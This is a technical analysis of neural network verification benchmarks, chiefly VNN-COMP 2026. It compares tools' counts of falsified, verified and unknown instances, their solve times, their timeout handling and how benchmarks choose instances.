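Of the 7,296 runs, 86% ended without a verdict. Timeouts account for 43% of these inconclusive runs and memory limits for another 17%. The remaining 40% are "unknown" answers and errors. Manino and colleagues attribute the inconclusive outcomes to two causes: tools run out of resources, or they withhold a verdict as a defence against unsupported features. The tools' labels don't fully separate these causes. CBMC, for example, returns an error code when it runs out of time, so the true share of timeouts is somewhat higher than 43%.

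Tools differ widely in why they fail. ESBMC failed only because it ran out of time or memory, while 2LS answered "unknown" on 98% of the programs and timed out on four. 2LS's 898 failures are poor evidence that the programs are hard, since CBMC and ESBMC solved many of them.

One common reason for an "unknown" answer is that the program calls a mathematical function, such as an exponential, for which the verifier has no definition. Manino and colleagues tested this by adding the functions' source code to the 180 programs with such calls. CPAChecker went from 0 verdicts to 27, and PeSCo from 3 to 37. Most of the verdicts these two tools gave with the added code were wrong, so their earlier "unknown" answers had avoided errors. ESBMC's verdicts fell from 66 to 54. Missing definitions can't explain all the "unknown" answers, since 2LS gave at least 714 of them on programs without such calls.

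The competition's rules reward this kind of caution. Under VNN-COMP's scoring, CBMC would have scored −14,440 on this set and ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, 1,620. CBMC gave more than twice as many correct verdicts as ESBMC, but it would have lost 18,150 points for its 121 false alarms.

The proportions in the table come from software verifiers and may not hold for the specialised tools in VNN-COMP, which handle larger networks, but unknowns there have the same kinds of causes. SuperSimple, which doesn't branch, probably stopped long before the time limit on many of its 94 open ACAS Xu instances. SobolBox has a special search mode for networks with binary inputs and outputs that never reports "unsat", so an instance stays unknown if the search fails. Agate could not run networks in which the size of an intermediate result depends on the input, and its specification parser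 did not accept strict inequalities.

A timeout gives a lower bound on a verifier's solve time. If a verifier times out on an ACAS Xu instance after 116 seconds, its solve time is more than 116 seconds, and leaving the instance out of a comparison makes the verifier look faster than it is. If it gives up early, there is no such bound. Readers cannot separate the two cases in a table with only one "unknown" column.

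### Reporting unknowns as a band

Researchers who study robust image classifiers often avoid the problem by reporting a range. They run a verifier on a set of test images at a fixed perturbation size. The certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness. Let v be this share and t the share on which the verifier times out. On the remaining images, either the network's answer is wrong or the verifier has found a counterexample. The true robust accuracy r, which counts every correctly classified image without a counterexample, must then satisfy

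v ≤ r ≤ v + t.

The lower end assumes that every timeout hides a violation, and the upper end assumes that none does.

Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy and timeout rates for several networks that one of the 2026 benchmarks uses for its instances. One network, trained on CIFAR-10, has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, and the verifier timed out on another 14.33% of the images. The network's robust accuracy is therefore between 60.28% and 74.61%. If these figures refer to the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, the verifier timed out on 1,433 of them.

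More computing time can only narrow the band, because each additional proof raises the lower end and each additional counterexample lowers the upper end. While some images remain unresolved, ranking networks by certified accuracy alone can be misleading. Suppose a second network had a certified accuracy of 63% and timeouts on 2% of the images, which gives a band from 63% to 65%. It would rank above the first network, but the first might still be more robust.

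The band is valid only if the verifier is sound, because a wrong proof can push the lower end too high. It also has to include crashes and refusals along with timeouts, since the property may be violated in any of these cases. If both conditions hold, the band requires no assumption about the true outcomes of the unknown instances.

The correct answers in NeuroCodeBench 2.0 are known, so it can be used to check bounds on the share of properties that hold. ESBMC proved 76 properties, found 86 violations and left 750 programs undecided. These results put the share between 8%, if none of the undecided properties hold, and 91%, if all of them do. The true share, 49%, is within this range, but the range is too wide to be of much use.

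Dropping the unknowns can leave a ratio of verified to falsified instances that reflects the tool as much as the problems. ESBMC, 2LS and CBMC ran on the same 912 programs, but proofs made up 86% of 2LS's 14 verdicts and only 13% of CBMC's, partly because of CBMC's false alarms. Looking only at solved instances happens to work well for ESBMC, since 47% of its verdicts are proofs.

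## How many instances end as falsified, verified or unknown?

In the regular track of the 2026 competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, verified 1,982 of the 3,373 instances and falsified 1,182, according to the result tables in Ladner and colleagues. Of the remaining 209 instances (about 6% of the total), it gave no verdict on 208 and a verdict that the organisers counted as incorrect on one.

As on ACAS Xu, this ratio mostly reflects the choice of networks and specifications, so it doesn't mean that proofs are easier. The counts are more informative about difficulty if we look at which instances the best tool fails to solve and which verdicts a very simple tool can reach.

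### Results by benchmark

The table lists 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks separately. An instance is "open" if α,β-CROWN gave no correct verdict on it. The last two columns give the counts for SuperSimple, the minimal tool that does not branch. A dash means SuperSimple has no results on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Instances | Falsified | Verified | Open | SuperSimple falsified | SuperSimple verified |
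|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 1,080 | 662 | 418 | 0 | 662 | 161 |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 200 | 0 | 123 | 77 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 200 | 33 | 127 | 40 | 33 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 200 | 38 | 139 | 23 | 35 | 0 |
| NN4Sys (databases, video streaming) | 194 | 0 | 194 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 186 | 47 | 139 | 0 | 38 | 54 |
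| CORA (digits and photographs) | 180 | 127 | 25 | 28 | 126 | 21 |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 150 | 29 | 121 | 0 | 29 | 120 |
| Challenging certified training (photographs) | 60 | 11 | 27 | 22 | 11 | 0 |
| SoundnessBench (synthetic) | 60 | 45 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 36 | 0 | 9 | – | – |
| The other 13 | 818 | 154 | 655 | 9 | 73 | 151 |
| All 24 | 3,373 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 209 | 1,007 | 544 |

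Five image classification benchmarks contain 190 of the 209 open instances: ViT with 77, CIFAR-100 with 40, CORA with 28, TinyImageNet with 23 and challenging certified training with 22. α,β-CROWN left 23% of the instances in these five open, but fewer than 1% in the other 19. It solved every instance in 13 benchmarks.

Network size alone does not explain this pattern. The largest network in the competition, VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN verified all 18 of its instances. Some of their specifications allow only one pixel to change, which keeps the input set small. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, yet they account for more than a third of the open instances.

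The traffic-sign benchmark is the only one in the regular track where no tool verified any instance. α,β-CROWN falsified 36 of the 45 instances, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. The benchmark's networks are binarised, meaning they round many internal values to +1 or −1. Rounding makes the output jump instead of changing smoothly, which is probably why gradient-based attacks differ so much in their success here. The other nine instances remain unknown, either because the tools could not prove true properties or because they missed violations.

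### How much safeNLP contributes

safeNLP alone supplies 662 of the 1,182 falsified instances, or 56%, and 21% of the verified ones. Its two networks are small, with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons each, and SuperSimple found a counterexample to every one of the 662. A statement about "violations in the 2026 competition" is therefore to a large extent a statement about these two networks.

There are several reasonable ways to compute the shares, and they give different answers:

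| How the instances count | Falsified | Verified | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every instance counts equally | 35% | 59% | 6% |
| Every instance counts equally, without safeNLP | 23% | 68% | 9% |
| Every benchmark counts equally | 28% | 65% | 7% |

There are 1.7 proofs for each violation with safeNLP included and 3 without it. The ratio varies much more between individual benchmarks. α,β-CROWN found no violations on four of them and more violations than proofs on five. In the extended track, which has six less popular benchmarks, the same tool found more violations than proofs overall, falsifying 154 of the 245 instances and verifying the other 91. In two of those benchmarks, each with 50 instances, every instance had a counterexample.

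### What the open instances could be

If the verdicts of α,β-CROWN are right, the share of violated properties in the regular track is between 35%, if all 209 unsolved properties hold, and 41%, if all of them are violated. This range is narrow because the tool solved so many of the properties. It can be much wider for a single benchmark, such as CIFAR-100, where between 17% and 37% of the properties are violated.

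Open properties may be false even when strong attacks find no counterexample. On the CORA benchmark, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each falsified exactly 127 instances, which could suggest that the remaining open properties hold. But the attacks may have stopped at the same point because they all follow gradients and miss the same counterexamples. On SoundnessBench, which contains counterexamples planted to be hard for gradient attacks to reach, α,β-CROWN found 45 and SuperSimple found none.

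Other tools may solve instances that the winner leaves open. Vibecheck falsified 39 TinyImageNet instances, one more than α,β-CROWN. The difference is far larger on ViT, where ACT reported all 200 instances as verified, including the 77 that α,β-CROWN left open. If ACT is right, the number of open instances in the regular track falls from 209 to 132.

There are good reasons to doubt those 77 proofs. ACT verified only 35 instances on CIFAR-100, against 127 for the winner, so its methods do not seem to be stronger in general. The organisers also counted ten of its verdicts on other benchmarks as incorrect. They could not catch errors on ViT, because the proposers had already removed the instances for which an attack found a counterexample, and no tool falsified any of the remaining ones. Ladner and colleagues repeat the proposers' warning that this version of the benchmark may fail to reveal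 unsound verifiers. The 200 instances make up a quarter of the proofs ACT reported.

### How far an attack and simple bounds get

Konstantin Kaulen built SuperSimple partly to show which benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer separate modern verifiers. It ran on the machine without a graphics processor. The number of instances it solves roughly measures how many need neither branching nor elaborate engineering.

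SuperSimple falsified 1,007 instances and verified 544, which are 85% and 27% of the winner's counts. These percentages depend on safeNLP and on which benchmarks have results for SuperSimple (only 16 of the 24), as well as on the method. Ladner and colleagues leave a tool out of a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance. On some of the eight missing benchmarks, though, a technical problem is the more likely cause. One example is a set of aircraft maintenance networks from Collins Aerospace, on which seven other tools solved every instance.

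| Benchmarks compared | Violations, as a share of the winner's | Proofs, as a share of the winner's |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 85% | 27% |
| All except safeNLP | 66% | 24% |
| The 16 with SuperSimple results | 93% | 34% |
| Those 16 except safeNLP | 81% | 32% |

In every row, the simple tool comes much closer to the winner on violations than on proofs. The size of the difference is less certain because the share of violations ranges from 66% to 93%.

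The first column is also biased, because the winner's count includes only violations that some method could find, and the hardest ones may be among the open instances. If all 209 open properties were violated, SuperSimple would have found 72% of all violations in the regular track. If all 209 held, it would have proven 25% of the true properties. Whatever the truth about the open instances, SuperSimple found at least 72% of the violations and proved at most 27% of the true properties, provided that the winner's verdicts are correct.

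On the 16 benchmarks, SuperSimple found 80 fewer violations than α,β-CROWN. SoundnessBench accounts for 45 of this difference and SAT ReLU, which encodes logic puzzles as networks, for 16. Both are synthetic and exist to test verifiers. The rest comes from ACAS Xu (nine), a benchmark on power grids (six), TinyImageNet (three) and CORA (one). The two tools falsified equally many instances on each of the other ten benchmarks, two of which contain no known violations.

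The missing proofs are spread much more widely. SuperSimple verified 1,063 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN overall, and fewer on each of the 16 benchmarks. The gap ranges from 1 instance on MalBeWare to 257 on safeNLP. SuperSimple verified no instances on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, partly because the benchmarks' proposers had filtered out instances that a basic form of bound propagation could verify.

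Proofs can also be easy, as in the MalBeWare benchmark. SuperSimple solved 149 of the benchmark's 150 instances, tying with NeuralSAT and Bright for second place, ahead of eight other tools. By the standard Kaulen set for his tool, this benchmark is largely solved.

### Do the other tools show the same pattern?

SuperSimple is designed to be weak at proofs, so its results might exaggerate the difference. A fairer test compares all the tools on instances whose answers are known. Ten benchmarks, not including safeNLP, come close to this because α,β-CROWN solved all of their instances, and they contain both violations and proofs. Together they have 206 falsified and 668 verified instances. The last two columns of the table show how many of these each tool solved, and the columns before them give each tool's totals for the whole regular track.

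| Tool | Falsified, all 24 | Verified, all 24 | Share of the 206 violations | Share of the 668 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 100% | 100% |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 99% | 100% |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 98% | 84% |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 93% | 88% |
| Bright | 1,022 | 1,026 | 79% | 66% |
| NNV | 963 | 1,028 | 83% | 69% |
| CORA | 898 | 878 | 65% | 74% |
| n2v | 1,045 | 632 | 85% | 44% |
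| ACT | 759 | 799 | 76% | 63% |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 68% | 45% |
| nnenum | 695 | 683 | 54% | 49% |
| SobolBox | 355 | 204 | 66% | 29% |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0% | 14% |

Several tools skipped some of these benchmarks, which lowers both shares. Even so, nine of the twelve tools below the winner found a larger share of the violations than of the proofs. The difference is largest for n2v, a Python successor to NNV that entered for the first time, with 85% of the violations and 44% of the proofs.

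Three tools don't fit this pattern. Vibecheck missed two violations and no proofs, which is close to a tie. Agate scored zero on violations because of the bug that spoiled its counterexamples. CORA did better on proofs than on violations, mainly because it reported no violations on the Collins Aerospace networks, where the others found 17. An earlier version of CORA found all 23 violations in that benchmark in the 2025 results of Kaulen and colleagues, so its zero in 2026 looks more like a software fault than a sign that the counterexamples were hard to find.

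The synthetic benchmark SAT ReLU supplies 50 of the 206 violations and makes the difference between the shares of violations and proofs found look larger. NNV and n2v both falsified all 50 of its violated instances and verified none of the other 50. Without this benchmark, NNV found 78% of the violations and 75% of the proofs, and ACT found 68% of each, so SAT ReLU accounts for most or all of the difference for these two tools. The difference remains clear for PyRAT and n2v.

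The strongest tools also show the smallest differences in counts between violations and proofs, since they solve nearly every instance on these ten benchmarks. The difference can therefore disappear once a tool is good enough for the benchmark, even if proofs still take much longer.

### A runner-up written with an AI coding tool

Vibecheck, which came second, was new in 2026. It combines techniques from several older verifiers with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they mostly directed an AI model to write it. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers.

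It scored 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0 and solved 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN and 429 more than third-placed PyRAT. It had the best or joint-best score on 15 of the 24 benchmarks. nnenum, an older verifier that people at the same university wrote without this method, solved 1,378 instances and came eleventh, though it entered only 12 benchmarks.

The organisers recorded no incorrect verdicts for Vibecheck. This is strong evidence that its 1,161 counterexamples are correct and weaker evidence that its 1,947 proofs are. The same would be true of a hand-written tool.

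### Verdicts that contradict each other

The counts above treat a "verified" verdict as correct unless the organisers marked it as an error. That assumption failed for hundreds of instances in 2025. SobolBox reported 795 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances as verified, while α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples to 647. At most 433 of the properties can hold, so at least 362 of SobolBox's proofs were false. The tables behind the official ranking still list them as verified and give SobolBox only 21 errors on that benchmark.

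NNV's results on CIFAR-100 showed a similar conflict in the same year. NNV reported 190 of 200 instances as verified and α,β-CROWN falsified 29, so at least 19 instances received conflicting verdicts. NNV received no penalty and had the best score on the benchmark. A second evaluation by Kaulen and colleagues, which allowed counterexamples a small numerical tolerance, lists 437 incorrect results for SobolBox instead of 55, and 19 for NNV instead of none.

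For 2026, we can detect some such conflicts by adding the largest number of instances that any tool verified on a benchmark to the largest number that any tool falsified. If the sum exceeds the number of instances in the benchmark, at least one instance received both verdicts. The sum never exceeds that number in the regular track, but there could still be conflicts that this check misses.

In one benchmark of the extended track, at least one instance counts as both verified and falsified. The benchmark has 50 instances on adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN verified 34 of them, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each falsified 17, but 34 and 17 add up to 51. No tool lost points for this. The likely reason is a new rule for counterexamples that miss the output condition by at most 0.0001 when the organisers run the network. These counterexamples earn full points, but tools that reported the instance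 as verified are not penalised. Whether the property holds in such a case depends on rounding errors.

### Comparison with earlier editions

In 2025, α,β-CROWN also won, with 1,082 falsified and 1,493 verified instances. In 2026, it falsified 100 more instances and verified 489 more. Most of this change comes from the different list of benchmarks, so it doesn't show that verifiers are getting better at proofs in particular.

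| α,β-CROWN, regular track | Falsified | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, 16 benchmarks | 1,082 | 1,493 |
| 2026, the same 16 benchmarks | 1,093 | 1,522 |
| 2026, 8 benchmarks new to the track | 89 | 460 |
| 2026, all 24 benchmarks | 1,182 | 1,982 |

The eight additions include ViT, an object detection benchmark and VGGNet16, none of which has a known violation. Seven of the eight were in the extended track in 2025 and moved up because more teams voted for them. The vote therefore changed the balance between proofs and violations far more than changes in the tools did.

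Even the 16 shared benchmarks don't contain the same instances every year, because proposers draw many of them at random. α,β-CROWN solved every MalBeWare and Collins Aerospace instance in both years, so changes in the number of violations can only come from the draw. Violations rose from 19 to 29 on MalBeWare and fell from 23 to 17 on the Collins Aerospace networks.

CIFAR-100 is the clearest candidate for real progress. α,β-CROWN solved 129 of its 200 instances in 2025 and 160 in 2026, and 27 of the 31 additional verdicts were proofs. The team had improved its tool between the two years, but the new draw of instances may also have been easier, and we can't separate the two explanations from the totals.

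Totals from earlier years are even harder to compare because the regular track has grown. It had 12 benchmarks in 2024, its first year, according to Brix and colleagues. It had 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the totals would have risen even if the tools had not improved. Measuring a trend would require running old and new versions of a tool on the same instances with the same time limits. For future editions, Ladner and colleagues suggest scored benchmarks that track progress from year to year.

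## How much sooner are falsified instances solved than verified ones?

On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN typically found a counterexample in about a third of a second and finished a proof in just under two seconds. This gap varies widely between tools, and some have no gap. Ladner and colleagues list each tool's time on each instance, which allows a comparison by verdict.

The table below covers the first 55 ACAS Xu instances (0 to 54), of which 49 are verified and 6 are falsified. Each cell gives the median time in seconds, with the fastest and slowest times in brackets. The last column is the median for verified instances divided by the median for falsified ones.

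| Tool | Falsified | Verified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0.33 (0.31–0.47) | 1.84 (1.51–2.47) | 5.6 |
| Vibecheck | 1.19 (0.99–3.79) | 4.07 (3.30–5.39) | 3.4 |
| PyRAT | 2.24 (0.98–5.82) | 1.56 (1.11–2.76) | 0.7 |
| CORA | 4.62 (1.03–7.99) | 4.72 (2.05–10.0) | 1.0 |
| NNV | 7.29 (7.22–8.24) | 20.7 (18.9–98.3) | 2.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 0.56 (0.13–17.4) | 11.5 (11.1–30.9) | 21 |
| Bright | 0.35 (0.32–48.9) | 14.1 (11.0–98.5) | 40 |

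For α,β-CROWN, the verified times come from 21 of the 49 instances. These 21 seem typical, since PyRAT's median was 1.56 seconds on them and 1.58 seconds on the other 28. The table omits two verified instances that NNV did not solve and one falsified instance that NeuralSAT did not solve.

Five of the seven tools were faster on falsified instances. CORA took about the same time on both, and PyRAT was slower on the falsified ones. CORA's times may be similar because its method, which repeatedly tightens an enclosure around the unsafe inputs, can end in either verdict.

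Six falsified instances are a small sample, and the difficult ones differ from tool to tool. Bright found five of the six counterexamples in at most 0.35 seconds each, but needed 48.9 seconds for instance 47. ACT took 76.1 seconds on instance 49, which Bright falsified in 0.35 seconds. NeuralSAT found three counterexamples in under 0.6 seconds each and two in about 17 seconds each, longer than most of its proofs took. Tools seem to find a violation quickly if their first search succeeds, but can otherwise take as long as they would for a proof.

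The verified instances are also a mixture. The first 45 are probably property 1 on each of the 45 networks, because all of them hold and the verdicts vary after that. Bright took at most 21 seconds on each of these, but between 50 and 99 seconds on each of the four verified instances that follow. Those four are a better comparison for the six falsified instances, which come from the same part of the list. On these ten instances alone, the ratio rises from 5.6 to 6.6 for α,β-CROWN, from 1.0 to 1.6 for CORA and from 40 to over 200 for Bright. PyRAT was still slightly slower on the falsified instances.

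These 55 instances are less than a third of the benchmark, so the spread of times over all 186 may be wider.

### Time spent before a proof

Many verified times are suspiciously similar. Of NeuralSAT's 49 proofs, 38 took between 11.1 and 11.9 seconds, although the networks differ and other tools' times on the same instances vary by a factor of ten or more. Bright's fastest proof took 11.0 seconds. These times suggest that each tool first runs a fixed-length stage, most likely an unsuccessful search for a counterexample, and then needs little time for the proof itself.

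If so, the gap partly depends on how long the developer sets the search for counterexamples to run. Halving that time would make most of the tool's proofs faster but might miss a few counterexamples.

A large gap can arise without any proof. SobolBox reported "unsat" on each of the first 45 instances after 65 to 69 seconds, and falsified instances 46, 48 and 50 in less than half a second each, more than a hundred times faster. But its "unsat" verdicts are unsound, and the 65 to 69 seconds only measure how long it searches before giving up.

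The gap can also shrink when developers speed up the proofs. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team introduced a technique that discards parts of the input region during branch and bound. According to the team's description in Kaulen and colleagues, this can cut the total running time by more than half when verifying that a neural controller is stable. Any ratio of solve times therefore applies to a particular version of a tool and its settings.

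### Start-up time

A tool needs time to load its software and prepare the graphics processor before it can work on an instance. On the organisers' trivial networks, this overhead was 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN, 7.5 for PyRAT, 1.7 for Vibecheck and 1.0 for CORA.

The rules say that the organisers subtract this overhead from the total run time. The times in the table must already exclude it, because α,β-CROWN could not otherwise have found a counterexample in 0.33 seconds. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect the difference between two times, but it can change their ratio a great deal. For α,β-CROWN, the difference between the medians is always about 1.5 seconds unless short times are rounded up, while the ratio depends on how we treat the overhead:

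| Treatment of start-up time | Falsified | Verified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included in full | 5.93 s | 7.44 s | 1.3 |
| Subtracted, as in the published times | 0.33 s | 1.84 s | 5.6 |
| Subtracted, with times below 1 s raised to 1 s | 1.00 s | 1.84 s | 1.8 |
| Subtracted, with a further 0.3 s of start-up removed | 0.03 s | 1.54 s | 51 |

The third row applies the rule that the organisers used in 2021 and 2022, when they still awarded a time bonus. The fourth row is hypothetical but plausible. The organisers subtract the shortest start-up they observed, so an ordinary run probably still contains a little start-up time. If α,β-CROWN usually needs 5.9 seconds to start instead of 5.6, almost all of its 0.33 seconds on a falsified instance is start-up rather than search.

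Which row matters depends on how someone uses the tool. A person who checks a single ACAS Xu property waits about 6 seconds for a counterexample and 7.5 seconds for a proof, a small difference. For a program that loads the verifier once and then checks thousands of properties, the times without overhead are more relevant. Ladner and colleagues list a batch-processing mode among their ideas for future competitions.

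Runs on trivial networks also don't measure how long a tool takes to load a large network. Loading the image classifier with 138 million parameters could take much longer than loading an ACAS Xu network, and this time remains in the published figures. It adds the same amount to falsified and verified runs, which pushes their ratio towards 1.

When solve times are only a second or two, the difference in seconds is therefore more reliable than the ratio. The ratio becomes more informative when proofs take minutes, because a few seconds of overhead then hardly affect the solve time.

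### What to do with timeouts

The simplest summary of solve times leaves out instances the tool failed to solve. Suppose a tool runs on ten instances with a time limit of 100 seconds. It finds five counterexamples, in 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 seconds, completes three proofs, in 2, 4 and 30 seconds, and times out on the other two instances.

The median solve time is 0.5 seconds for the falsified instances and 4 seconds for the verified ones, a ratio of 8. If the two open properties hold, the tool would need more than 100 seconds to prove each, so the median for the five true properties would be 30 seconds and the ratio would be 60. If both are violated, the median for the seven violations rises to 0.6 seconds and the ratio falls to about 7. Leaving out timeouts therefore understates the gap if most of the open properties hold. That is plausible after a strong attack has failed, but their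 verdicts are unknown.

Another common summary is a penalised average, which counts each timeout as if the tool had solved the instance at the time limit, or at some multiple of it. It accounts for the unsolved instances, but the result depends on the limit. The table below shows the effect on the five true properties if the two open ones hold and need more than 1,000 seconds each.

| Time limit | Proofs completed | Median of completed proofs | Average with timeouts counted at the limit | Median of all five |
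|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 2 | 3 s | 7.2 s | more than 10 s |
| 100 s | 3 | 4 s | 47.2 s | 30 s |
| 1,000 s | 3 | 4 s | 407.2 s | 30 s |

Raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 seconds yields no additional proofs but multiplies the average by almost nine. The median of all five properties stays at 30 seconds because changing the limit doesn't change the order of the times. If the tool times out on more than half of the properties, as in the first row, we know only that the median exceeds the limit.

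Leaving out a failure can also exaggerate the gap, as it does in NeuralSAT's ACAS Xu times. NeuralSAT found no counterexample for instance 49, although other tools did, so the property is violated. Without this instance, NeuralSAT's median on falsified instances is 0.56 seconds. Counting it as slower than the other five raises the median to 8.7 seconds, halfway between 0.56 and 16.8, and lowers the ratio of verified to falsified times from 21 to 1.3.

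### An independent comparison on image networks

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, compared eight verifiers without tuning them, as a newcomer might use them, on 79 image classification networks from the research literature. Of these, 41 were trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 38 on the photographs of CIFAR-10. For each network, König checked local robustness around 100 images, allowing every pixel value to change by up to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each run had a limit of 3,600 seconds. The whole study, which also covered other perturbation sizes, took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

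König doesn't report separate times for falsified and verified instances. Comparing the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks comes close, because most of the solved MNIST properties hold and nearly all of the solved CIFAR-10 properties are violated. The table shows the results of VeriNet, a verifier that runs on a CPU, for ReLU networks.

| VeriNet, ReLU networks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances that at least one processor-based verifier solved | 1,913 | 972 |
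| Instances that VeriNet solved | 1,799 | 841 |
| Share of VeriNet's solved instances that it verified | 93% | 2% |
| Published average time, with unsolved instances counted as 3,600 s | 263 s | 500 s |
| Average time on the instances that VeriNet solved | 52 s | 17 s |

The last row is calculated from the published averages by subtracting 3,600 seconds for each unsolved instance. In the published averages, VeriNet is slower on CIFAR-10, where it mostly found counterexamples, than on MNIST, where it mostly completed proofs. Among the instances it solved, those from MNIST took about three times as long as those from CIFAR-10. This fits the pattern of proofs taking longer than counterexamples, but it is weak evidence because the CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks also differ in other ways.

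The published averages also count failures unrelated to time. BaDNB, which runs on a graphics processor, averages 1,760 seconds on the MNIST networks, but about 1,750 of those seconds come from the 1,120 instances it failed to solve. König attributes many of those failures to unsupported network structures or unspecified technical errors. A run that crashed immediately would add an hour to the total, so this average mostly measures how many networks the tool could handle.

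A time limit can greatly affect a tool's average time while having little effect on how many instances it solves, as the results for α,β-CROWN show. On the MNIST networks, it solved 2,247 of the 2,308 instances that at least one GPU-based tool solved, taking about a second each on average. Its average time over all 2,308 was 96 seconds, of which 95 came from the 61 unsolved instances.

König then cut the time limit for tools that run on GPUs to about 77 seconds, so that a run would cost about as much as an hour on a CPU. With this limit, α,β-CROWN solved 2,245 instances instead of 2,247, and its average time would have been about 3 seconds instead of 96. On the CIFAR-10 networks, it solved 1,819 instead of 1,828. Most instances were either solved within 77 seconds or not solved within an hour.

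BaDNB lost more from the shorter limit. It solved 2,217 instances on the CIFAR-10 networks instead of 2,332. König credits it with only 86 proofs on these networks, so at least 29 of the 115 lost instances must have been violations that took it longer than 77 seconds to find. So violations are not always found quickly, at least by a tool run with its default settings.

### The cost of runs that reach the limit

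Timeouts can also take up much of a study's computing time, as König's averages suggest. Ladner and colleagues describe a larger case from the preparation of the competition's benchmark on certified training. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six networks, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out, and these took almost 35 days of computing time. The number of timeouts ranged from 132 to 1,433 per network, so the total mostly reflects the hardest networks.

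One way to reduce the computation needed is to stop runs early if they are unlikely to succeed, an idea Kaulen, König and Hoos wrote about in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-Based Neural Network Verification* (2025). Kaulen cites the paper as a reason for building SuperSimple, since the computing demands of complete verification keep growing.

Stopping early also changes what the statistics mean. In the example with ten instances, suppose the tool gives up on the two open properties after 10 seconds each instead of 100. If we record stopping times, the average for the five true properties falls from 47.2 to 11.2 seconds, although no proof has become faster. The runs now show only that the two proofs need more than 10 seconds. Comparisons between tools that stop early and tools that don't should therefore count unsolved instances at the same time limit for both.

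### Cactus plots

Competition reports often show solve times in a cactus plot, which plots how many instances each tool has solved by each point in time. Ladner and colleagues include one for every benchmark and two for the whole competition. A cactus plot doesn't need a value for unsolved instances, since the curve ends below the total. It also shows whether a tool solves most instances quickly or keeps solving more until the time limit.

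However, a curve that combines both verdicts doesn't show which kind of instance a tool solves quickly. Two tools can look very different on the same plot for reasons that only become clear after separating the verdicts. The first 55 ACAS Xu instances provide an example:

| Solved within 2 seconds | Falsified (of 6) | Verified (of 49) | Both (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 1 | 46 | 47 |
| Vibecheck | 4 | 0 | 4 |

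Within 2 seconds, Vibecheck had found four of the six counterexamples and PyRAT only one, but PyRAT was faster on proofs. A plot combining proofs and counterexamples would make PyRAT look far faster at that point, because the sample contains eight times as many verified instances as falsified ones. On a benchmark with mostly violations, Vibecheck could look faster.

The remedy is to draw two curves for each tool, one showing the percentage of all instances falsified within a given time and the other the percentage verified. In the example with ten instances, the falsified curve would reach 50% after 0.8 seconds. The verified curve would start at 2 seconds and reach 30% after 30 seconds, and the remaining 20% of instances would be unsolved at the time limit. Dividing by all ten instances avoids guessing which of the unsolved properties hold. The curves show how soon a user can expect each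 verdict, but a verified curve that ends at 30% may mean either that proofs are hard or that few of the properties are true.

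## How far does the choice of instances create the gap?

Benchmark proposers choose the instances, and many select on features that make violations easy to find or proofs hard. These choices can change the ratio of proofs to violations, and the ratio of their solve times, by a large factor. They explain much less of the difference in how many instances a simple tool and the winner solve.

### The robustness radius

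The most important choice for a local robustness instance is the perturbation size ε. Every input has a robustness radius r*, below which the property holds and above which a counterexample exists. The distance between ε and r* also affects how hard it is to verify or falsify the property.

The one-input network used earlier to explain bounds shows the effect. Its margin is

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1.5 − |x|.

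If x varies between −ε and ε, the radius is 1.5, and interval bounds give a lower bound of 1.5 − 2ε on the margin.

| ε | Smallest true margin | Interval bound | Share of allowed inputs that are counterexamples | What settles the instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0% | the first bound |
| 1.4 | 0.1 | −1.3 | 0% | a split at x = 0 |
| 1.6 | −0.1 | −1.7 | 6% | about 16 random samples |
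| 3.0 | −1.5 | −4.5 | 50% | about 2 random samples |

Instances take longest to solve when their perturbation radius is close to the smallest radius at which a counterexample exists. Far below that radius, a simple bound proves the property, and far above it, almost any search finds a counterexample.

In larger networks, proof times can rise steeply as ε approaches the radius r* from below. If the smallest true margin is m_min and the verifier's bound is too low by an error E, the verifier can prove the property only if E < m_min. Near r*, m_min shrinks to zero, so the verifier has to keep splitting until the error is tiny. If it splits the input range into boxes and the error is proportional to a box's width, halving the error means halving every side, which turns one box into 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. This is a worst case, because only the boxes with a small margin need the finer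 split.

Benchmark proposers rarely know r*, since computing it would settle the instance for every ε, but they can bracket it. A counterexample at distance 0.01 shows that r* is at most 0.01, and a proof at 0.004 shows that it is at least 0.004. An attack and a simple bounding method therefore give upper and lower limits with little compute, and filtering instances with these two methods amounts to choosing where ε lies relative to r*.

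### Run times at different perturbation sizes

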